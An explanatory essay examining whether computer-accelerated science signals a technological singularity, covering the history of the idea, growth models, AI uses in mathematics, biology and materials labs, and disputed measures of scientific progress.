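# Faster science through computation and the onset of a singularity

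## The argument and its terms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so dominated by superhuman intelligence, that earlier patterns of human affairs no longer hold. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving smoothly, for example by going to infinity. The term covers several different accounts of the future, one of which centers on science. Computers help researchers make discoveries, some of those discoveries lead to better computers, and the better computers help researchers discover more. If each cycle is faster than the last, science should speed up early, and a visible acceleration would be the first sign that a singularity had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made a version of this case in a 2025 essay, though its parts are much older.

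Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Computers raise the rate of scientific discovery.
2. Some of the discoveries make computers better.
3. Better computers raise the rate of discovery again, and the cycle repeats.
4. The first visible effect of the cycle is faster science.
5. So faster science is the first sign of a singularity.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical, and hardly anyone disputes them in a weak form. Physicists worked out how semiconductors behave, engineers used that knowledge to build transistors, and physicists now run simulations on computers made from them. The open question is how large the effects are. If a project needs a month of calculation and two years of waiting for mice to age, a computer that does the calculation in an hour makes that part about 700 times faster but shortens the whole project by only 4%.

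Step 3 combines an empirical claim, that the next generation of computers will help scientists as much as the last one did, with a mathematical claim, that repeated rounds of help add up to a runaway. Once someone has measured the gain from each round, arithmetic can settle the second claim. A feedback loop can exist without causing a runaway. Suppose better computers raise the pace of discovery by 20%, the extra discoveries improve computers enough to raise it a further 10%, the next round adds 5%, and the gain keeps halving. Even if the rounds continue forever, together they raise the pace by only about 46%.

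Step 4 is also empirical, since it predicts the order of events. The prediction is not obvious, because the loop passes through computing. Its effects might appear in chip design or software well before they reach biology, and engineers at a few companies might notice them years before they affected any statistic on science as a whole.

Step 5 depends partly on whether the definition of "singularity" includes a self-feeding rise in the pace of discovery. It also involves inferring a cause from its effect. Even if every singularity would begin with faster science, science can speed up for other reasons, such as more researchers, more money or one very good new instrument. How strongly a speedup suggests a singularity depends on how often science speeds up without one.

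### Three kinds of growth

People use "accelerating" to mean at least three different things, and the mathematical part of step 3 depends on which one is meant. The table shows a hypothetical field that starts at 100 discoveries a year, all assumed to matter equally. In each row, the pace has doubled by year 10.

| Discoveries per year | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 17.5 | Year 18.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
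| One-off speed-up | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Steady exponential growth | 100 | 200 | 283 | 336 | 367 |
| Accelerating growth | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

In a one-off speed-up, a new tool doubles the number of discoveries a field makes each year, and the rate then stays at that level. The speed-up doesn't itself produce a second doubling; for that, somebody has to invent another tool.

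Under steady exponential growth, the pace of discovery rises by about 7% a year and doubles every ten years. The absolute gains keep getting bigger (100 extra discoveries a year after the first decade, another 200 after the second), so people living through it could fairly say that science was speeding up. But each generation sees the same proportional change as the one before, so no decade stands out as a starting point.

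Accelerating growth, in the strict sense, means that the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half. If the doubling times kept halving, their sum (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) would approach 20 years, and the pace would reach infinity in year 20. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. No real rate of discovery could become infinite, because something it depends on would run out first.

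Accelerating growth does not always imply such a date, either. If the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5 (ten divided by one, two, three, four and so on), each is quicker than the one before, but their total time grows without limit. The pace eventually exceeds any given level but never becomes infinite.

Someone who counted discoveries only in year 0 and year 10 would get 100 and 200 in all three cases. Telling the cases apart takes a longer series that is good enough to show whether the doubling time is shrinking. Even then, the future can differ from the past. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) considers the possibility that nature holds only a finite number of useful facts, which become harder to find as fewer remain. Knowledge would then follow an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and later levelling off. Some writers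 have used "singularity" for the midpoint of such a curve, when growth starts to slow.

### Von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. In the passage as Sandberg reproduces it, this progress seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not make clear which of the two men had the idea, although later writers have credited it to von Neumann. It also does not explain why technology speeds up.

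In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Those could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

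Von Neumann's version, as Ulam reported it, needs no machine intelligence of any kind. People could do all the inventing, and the singularity would be the speed of the change. In Good's version, the explosion starts only once a machine is better at design than its designers, however quickly human engineers may be working. The meaning of "first sign" therefore depends on the version. In von Neumann's, faster science is an early part of the process itself, whereas in Good's, faster science before that point is at most a forerunner, and the explosion might never follow.

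The five-step argument falls between Good's version and von Neumann's. It includes Good's feedback, in which a technology helps to produce its own successor, but human scientists can stay involved throughout, as they do in von Neumann's version.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did more than anyone to popularize the term, thought this middle position unstable in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The loop might fail if people never managed to automate the design work needed for further hardware improvements. In that scenario, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful computers that could not be improved further. He expected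 this outcome to look like a golden age and also to be the end of progress. His view that a loop with human designers eventually stalls is a conjecture about how quickly design gets harder.

Yet Vinge's own examples make the distinction less clear. He counted close cooperation between people and computers as one way to reach superhuman intelligence, and guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If a scientist with a powerful enough computer counts as superhuman, then Good's threshold is crossed gradually, and the five-step argument describes that process.

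Vinge's reason for expecting great speed is also close to step 1. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which tries things out in the world one generation at a time. Vinge argued that machines that ran such mental trials even faster would bring another jump of the same kind. The analogy gives some support to a large speed-up wherever a simulation can replace a real trial. It gives much less support to the idea that the speed-up would cause further speed-ups, since a single jump would fit the analogy equally well.

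### The sense the argument needs

By the late 1990s "singularity" had come to mean several things at once, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to pull them apart in a short comment on Vinge's essay, "Singularity and Predictability" (1998). He distinguished three claims:

- **Verticality**: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: somebody creates an artificial intelligence that exceeds human intelligence.
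- **Unpredictability**: there is a point beyond which people can foresee nothing, or almost nothing.

Others have divided the subject in much the same way. According to the forum LessWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky identified three schools of thought, which he named accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon.

Vinge appears to have believed all three of Bostrom's claims, but they can come apart. Bostrom himself doubted the last of them. "I am not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold," he wrote, in a passage that *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes. His reason was that people will build the first superintelligence and could choose its values, and anyone who knows what a very powerful agent values knows a good deal about the world it will bring about. (This assumes that the builders make no serious mistake.)

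Superintelligence can arrive without verticality. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence starts far below the human level and improves by the same amount every year. Observers hardly notice the progress while the machines are still very limited, but the machines then cross the fairly narrow human range and surpass it.

Verticality without superintelligence is the case that matters most for an argument about faster science, and Bostrom considered something close to it. He imagined that engineers could build almost anything atom by atom but had no superintelligent machines. He expected technology to progress very fast by the standards of his day, but would not have called this a singularity, because designing complicated machines and medical instruments would still be an enormous job that took years. In reply, Vinge treated verticality as a likely side effect of superintelligence.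 He appealed again to devices that run simulations faster than people can, in a passage that Finney (1998) copied to a futurist mailing list.

The five-step argument needs only one of Bostrom's three claims, verticality, and needs it to come about in a particular way. It does not require a superhuman mind or an unforeseeable future. Of the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg collected, the closest is "self improving technology", in which better technology makes it quicker to develop the next technology. His "accelerating change" is too broad, since it covers both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth and does not specify the cause. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) uses the term in a similar way to the argument, discussing the singularity as technological acceleration driven by AI.

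The argument does not need anything to become infinite. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) reserves the label "strong singularity" for machine intelligence that approaches infinity in finite time, and calls the singularity "weak" when machines merely overtake people. Few writers, if any, defend infinite progress as a real prospect. Vinge rejected that reading of "singularity" in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) and explained the mathematical analogy as the loss of some regularity.

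The modest sense makes the argument easier to defend, but the conclusion is smaller. Most careful definitions require more than speed. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds three features in every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century: acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, says that any version of it must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that the acceleration will lead to a break in human history. Faster science bears on the acceleration, but establishing the break would take a further argument about how a much higher rate of discovery changes the way people live.

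This argument also has trouble meeting Thorstad's demand for a named quantity. Its quantity is "the rate of scientific discovery", but there is no agreed way to count discoveries, and the number of papers can double while the number of important findings stays flat. Whether step 1 is true, and how large the speedup is, depends on which parts of a scientist's work computers make faster.

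## What computers do in research

A research project, much simplified, has seven stages. Researchers find out what others already know, form a hypothesis, calculate its consequences, search through candidates (molecules, designs, possible proofs), run experiments, analyze the data and check the result. Computers help at every stage, but much more at some than at others. Scientists have relied on them for calculation and data analysis since the 1950s. They started using computers to help form hypotheses much more recently, and people still do most laboratory work by hand.

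### Prior work and hypotheses

Keyword search of the literature is decades old, and few scientists could work without it. Language models can also find a relevant paper that uses different words for the same idea. One of the better demonstrations came to light through a mistaken claim in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalog of those problems, replied that "open" in his catalog meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, and OpenAI's staff retracted the claim. The search was still impressive, since few people know the problems better than Bloom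 does. The mathematician Terence Tao considered literature search of this kind the most immediate use of AI in his field.

People still overlook earlier work despite better search tools. OpenAI's press release about its result on the soficity problem, a question about infinite groups, left out two recent papers that had already made progress on the problem. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio complained about this to Scientific American, though he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper.

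It is harder to say what computers contribute to forming hypotheses. A language model can write a hundred plausible ones in a few minutes, but it is difficult to know which of them deserves a year of work. The hundreds of AI-written proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 provide some indirect evidence. Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

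### Simulation in place of experiment

If physicists know the laws that govern a system, they can use a computer to work out what the system will do without building it. In a famous early example, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam, who also wrote the tribute to von Neumann, studied a vibrating string in the early 1950s using MANIAC, a computer at Los Alamos. Mary Tsingou wrote the program.

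The Los Alamos group treated the string as a chain of up to 64 masses connected by springs. If the springs are ideal, meaning that their force is proportional to their stretch, the chain's motion splits into separate patterns of vibration, or modes, and energy that starts in one mode stays there. The group made the springs slightly imperfect, so that in suitable units a spring with stretch *s* pulled with force *s* + α*s*², where α was a small number. The extra term lets the modes exchange energy and makes the equations too hard to solve by hand. The computer instead calculated the force on every mass, advanced the masses by a tiny time step, and repeated this many thousands of times.

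Fermi and his colleagues put all the energy into the lowest mode and expected it to spread until every mode had about the same share, as it does when heat evens out in a solid. The energy moved into a few other modes, but then nearly all of it came back to the first one, and the chain returned almost to its starting shape. The group reported this in 1955. Ten years later, with more computing, Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal explained much of it by finding that waves in such a system can pass through one another and keep their shape.

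No laboratory of the time could have built a frictionless chain with exactly these springs and measured the energy in each mode, so the computer made a new kind of experiment possible as well as speeding up the work. The calculation could not show that any real string behaves this way, because a simulation is only as good as its equations. It also covered a limited time, and much longer calculations later found that energy in such chains often does spread out eventually.

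Simulation is now routine in many fields, including aircraft design, weather forecasting and astrophysics, but a much faster computer may improve a simulation only a little. If forecasters halve the spacing of a three-dimensional grid, they have eight times as many points to update and usually need time steps half as long, so the forecast takes about 16 times as much calculation.

### Learned prediction

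Sometimes scientists know the laws well enough but lack the computing power to calculate what follows from them. Proteins are the standard example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Physicists can write down the forces between the atoms, but simulating the whole folding process is impractical for most proteins. Measuring a single structure with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years.

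AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from known protein structures to predict new ones. John Jumper and colleagues described the second version in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The user supplies a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program searches databases for related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. A neural network uses these patterns to estimate the relative position of each pair of amino acids, places the atoms in space, and refines the result by feeding it back in a few times. The main prediction gives a position for every atom except the hydrogens, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

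In 2020, entrants in CASP, a blind competition, predicted the structures of proteins from their sequences before the experimental structures were public. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists now routinely look up these predictions, which makes structure prediction one of the most mature uses of AI in science.

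AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape but does not explain how the protein folds. It generally gives one shape, although many proteins switch between several as they work and some have no fixed shape. The 2021 version also left out the drug molecules and DNA that proteins attach to, which AlphaFold 3 added in 2024. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that even some high-confidence predictions were wrong in places.

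AlphaFold also depended on a great deal of experimental work. It was trained on protein structures that experimenters had been depositing in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. Most fields have no comparable collection of problems with reliable answers, so AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence about those fields than it might seem.

### Generate-and-check search

In a generate-and-check search, a model proposes a candidate and a separate procedure tests it. If the candidate fails, the model tries again, often using the error message as a guide. The model can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful if the test is reliable.

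Mathematics has an unusually good test for proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing them in steps so basic that a computer can check each one. A small part of the software, the kernel, does the checking, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI model that produced a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

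OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system of this kind, which worked on school competition problems. A language model searched for Lean proofs, the researchers added every proof that Lean accepted to the model's training data, and the retrained model then tried harder problems. After eight rounds it solved 41.2% of a standard set, against 29.3% for the previous best system. By 2026 researchers were using the method on unsolved problems.

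The clearest measurement comes from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems from his catalog for their importance and difficulty. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. A problem counted as solved only if the model produced a Lean proof or disproof that passed the checker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

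In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because nearly all the money went to failed attempts.

Epoch's test probably understates how much mathematics the models could do, since finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate tasks. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, the ordinary proof took up 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. A model could have found the right approach but reached its spending limit before finishing the Lean version. The result was also soon out of date. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), with many of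 the solutions coming in one release from OpenAI.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

That release, on October 6, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model produced nearly all of them, after OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. If all those claims hold up, the model fully solved about 230 problems, or about 6% of those it tried. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

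About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with a complete Lean proof, according to the company's repository, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that the company withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

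Other mathematicians disagreed about the collection's value. Michael Douglas of Harvard called its publication the start of a new era, Infobae reported, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University found some of the texts so bad that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. That seems right to me, since nobody can judge a search by its successes alone.

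Even after Lean accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and the accepted proof may not be the one in the paper. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs.

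The most thoroughly checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the help of the company's model Claude and released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the volunteers and organizations behind Lean declared full confidence in it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched its theorem to the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. The full proof superseded one of the strongest results in OpenAI's October release, a partial step toward the same hypothesis, after about six weeks.

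People can now check a proof without understanding it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expected some to follow once mathematicians had understood the new ideas, or once people had handed that job to AI as well. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had already removed technical complications from his own work. He also said, in remarks relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which mathematicians had not yet verified.

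### Laboratories and experiments

Robots have handled samples in large laboratories for decades, mostly by repeating a fixed procedure. In an autonomous laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. The A-Lab, a well-known example at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023).

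The researchers gave the A-Lab 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and moved the products to an X-ray machine, and software identified the resulting compounds from the X-ray pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system tried another recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days of continuous work, and described them as new.

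In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predicted crystals had different metals in separate, orderly positions. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the critics thought the metals had probably mixed at random across the same positions, which would make the products known compounds. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as intended. The problems were in the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns and in predictions that took too little account of disorder.

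A biological result from September 2026 raised the question of who deserved credit. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude added to years of human work, and we can't tell from the announcement how much time the model saved. A laboratory test would show whether the enzymes work, but not who had the idea.

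### Analyzing data and checking results

Data analysis is probably the stage of research where computers are most established. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces up to about a billion particle collisions a second, and the experiment depends on automatic filters that discard nearly all of them before a physicist sees any. By making analysis quick and easy, computers also make it easier to find patterns that aren't there. If a researcher tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50 will appear to succeed by chance.

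Checking other people's results has long been slow, but in mathematics it has recently become much faster. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually filled more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reported that it was formally verified only in November 2026. By then AI systems could translate whole bodies of mathematics into code that a computer can check. In September a large group of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and two months later the company said it could do the same in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

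Outside mathematics, software can detect faulty arithmetic, duplicated images and impossible statistics. It usually can't determine whether an experiment would give the same result again, so someone has to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Why cheap, reliable checking matters

Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's proposals is correct, and the check never rejects a correct one. Each success then costs about $10 in checking if a check costs a cent, and about $1 million if a check is a $1,000 experiment. If the model improved tenfold, to one correct proposal in 100, each success would still cost about $100,000 in experiments.

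Reliability matters just as much. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 proposals are correct, and the check accepts all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. It then accepts 999 wrong proposals, so only about 9% of the apparent discoveries are real. If the check wrongly accepts only one bad proposal in a million, about 99.9% are real. Lean is close to this second case, at least once someone has confirmed that the problem is stated correctly. If the A-Lab's critics are right, its automatic analysis was much closer to the 1% case.

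A reliable way to check answers also produces training data. In OpenAI's early prover, each verified proof helped the model find more. AlphaFold also had known answers to train on, because experimenters had spent decades determining protein structures. Software engineering resembles mathematics in that a program can be tested within seconds, though tests miss more errors than the proof checker Lean does.

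The fields with good checks are not necessarily the most important ones. Lean can confirm a theorem that nobody needs, and a treatment for aging would matter far more than most theorems. But testing whether such a treatment extends the life of mice still takes as long as the mice live.

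## Has science as a whole sped up?

Computers speed up some stages of research far more than others, and it is hard to tell whether science as a whole has become faster. Counts of papers, patents and scientists measure scientific activity, but the argument for a singularity depends on how much people's understanding or abilities grow each year.

### More papers and more researchers

Scientists are certainly publishing more. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) reports that publications in Web of Science, a large index of journals and conference papers, grew by 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021, roughly tripling. The number of university researchers in the countries it covers only doubled. Output per researcher rose from 2.0 papers a year to 3.3, although it has hardly grown since 2015.

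Computers probably explain some of that rise, but Tijssen and colleagues also mention stronger incentives to collaborate and a growing number of places to publish. A researcher can also double her paper count by splitting one study into two papers, without learning anything more. Papers per unit of university research spending have barely changed since about 2003.

The historian Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered this kind of counting in the 1960s, remarked that taking a measurement is much easier than working out what one has measured. He also saw that the growth couldn't last, because if the number of scientists kept rising at its historical rate, it would eventually exceed the number of people.

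A direct measure of knowledge would have to cover very different kinds of progress. *What drives the growth of black holes* (2025), an astrophysics review, separates progress in knowledge from progress in solving problems. It gives the example of a newly found planet around another star, which adds a fact but may not solve any problem. Dirac's delta function, a mathematical device, helped physicists solve problems without adding any fact about nature.

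Within a narrow field, researchers can sometimes measure quality directly. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) tracks protein science across 143,343 entries in the Protein Data Bank, using a standard score for how well each protein model fits the experimental data. But researchers can't add an improvement in that score to an improvement in batteries, so studies of science as a whole rely on indirect measures such as economic growth, expert opinion and citations.

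### Chollet's straight line

The AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress. By the figures he cites, the number of scientists in the world grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and computers became a million times faster after 1960. Yet physicists did not understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and he thought physics had, if anything, advanced slightly less in those 50 years than in the 50 before. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had made a related argument in 1978. As *Below the Surface* (2026) summarizes it, each further advance requires exponentially more resources, even though plenty remains to be discovered.

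Chollet illustrated the idea with a toy model. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average the first researcher collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that discovery gets exponentially harder, so exponential growth in effort produces only linear progress. He admitted that he had chosen the random distributions because he had no data.

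The model doesn't really support the straight line. After one, two and three researchers, the field's total impact is 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is close to 800 times the square root of the number of researchers. A short calculation shows that this rule holds until researchers have collected about two-thirds of all the impact in the field. Doubling the total impact therefore takes four times the effort, but exponentially growing effort would still produce exponentially growing knowledge, at half the rate, until most of the field's impact had been collected.

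More generally, whether progress looks linear depends on how it is measured. Weather forecasters have gained roughly one day of useful warning per decade, while their computers have become vastly more powerful. That progress is linear when measured in days. But small errors in a forecast multiply as the days pass, so each extra day requires starting errors to be smaller by about the same factor, and the same progress looks exponential when measured by the accuracy of the starting point. Chollet's comparison of physics in 1940 and 1990 uses no measure at all, so nobody can say whether the true figure is 2 or 50.

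### The rising cost of a doubling

As a crude measure of whether science has sped up, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research effort it takes to keep a technology or an economy growing at a given percentage rate. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so it also covers equipment and materials.

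*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research output for the United States as a whole by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital don't explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this growth fell by a little less than half while research effort rose 23-fold. Research productivity, which is productivity growth divided by research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year.

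Their best-known case is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The team collected research spending from 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, and used patents to estimate how much of it went to semiconductors. From 1971 to 2014 the doublings continued at about the same pace, while the research effort behind them rose 18-fold. The figure depends on which spending is counted, and the most conservative estimate is 8-fold.

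Research productivity also fell in nearly every other area examined. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the companies studied.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an early version of the study, objects to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. It argues that the latest doubling of chip density shouldn't be expected to take the same number of researchers as the first, because chips had become about 32 million times as dense and the latest doubling therefore added far more transistors. With the figures of Bloom and colleagues, doubling every two years for 43 years makes chips about 3 million times as dense. A unit of research effort in 2014 therefore added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971, but produced one-eighteenth as much percentage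 growth.

Both calculations are correct. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For a claim about accelerating growth, though, the percentage rate is what matters. By that standard Moore's law did not accelerate in those four decades, despite the 18-fold rise in effort. (What falling research productivity implies for a feedback loop is a separate question.)

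As the blog Nintil points out, Bloom and his co-authors calculated how much research effort progress requires and treated its pace more or less as given. Research productivity falls by definition whenever effort grows and the growth rate doesn't, so the study doesn't prove that science has slowed down.

There is also economic evidence of a slowdown. Ritter (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that American productivity is growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, even though research has expanded. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, while the White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities.

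Economic growth is a poor measure of scientific progress. The science writer Philip Ball, in The New World, lists the evidence for the Big Bang, dark energy and the Higgs boson as great discoveries that had no obvious economic benefit. Productivity can also change because companies get better or worse at using old ideas.

### Comparing Nobel prizes

In 2018, Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen took a more direct approach by asking physicists, chemists and life scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect and giant magnetoresistance, an example from Clancy's *Science is getting harder*. Collison and Nielsen used the answers to estimate how likely a discovery from each decade was to be judged more important than one from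 another decade.

Physicists gave their highest ratings to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, and mostly rated later decades lower. Chemists and life scientists rated the second half of the century above the first, but *Science is getting harder* reports no obvious trend within the second half for either field. Since the number of scientists grew enormously over the century, even constant ratings would suggest that each scientist contributes less.

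However, the survey largely misses changes in the number of important discoveries, because a committee gives one prize per field each year no matter how many discoveries deserve one. If physicists made two prize-worthy discoveries a year in the 1920s and ten a year in the 1970s, the survey would show only that the best of ten is probably somewhat better than the best of two. Older discoveries have also had more time for their importance to become clear.

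The graph also stops at the end of the 1980s, because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes by 2018. Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), found this suggestive in itself. According to Clancy, about 90% of prizes before the 1970s went to papers from the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only about half did. That could mean that recent work is weaker, but it could equally mean that good discoveries now come faster than committees can reward them. Later prizes for CRISPR gene editing and AlphaFold honored work from 2012 and 2020, so the shortage after 1990 was partly due to the delay in awarding prizes. The survey therefore gives almost no information about the decades in which computers spread through most of science.

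### The disruptiveness dispute

Citations can be used to score millions of papers without asking anyone to judge them. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used the CD index to measure whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. The index assumes that when a paper makes a real break with the past, people cite it and stop citing the papers it relied on.

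To calculate the index, one takes the later papers, usually from the next five years, and sorts them into three groups: *F* papers cite only the work in question, *B* papers cite both the work and at least one of its references, and *R* papers cite only the references. Then

CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

If *F* is 60 and the other two are 20 each, the index is 0.4. It ranges from −1, for work that purely consolidates, to 1, for work that makes its predecessors irrelevant. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating the behavior of electrons scores −0.22. Both were Nobel-winning work, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

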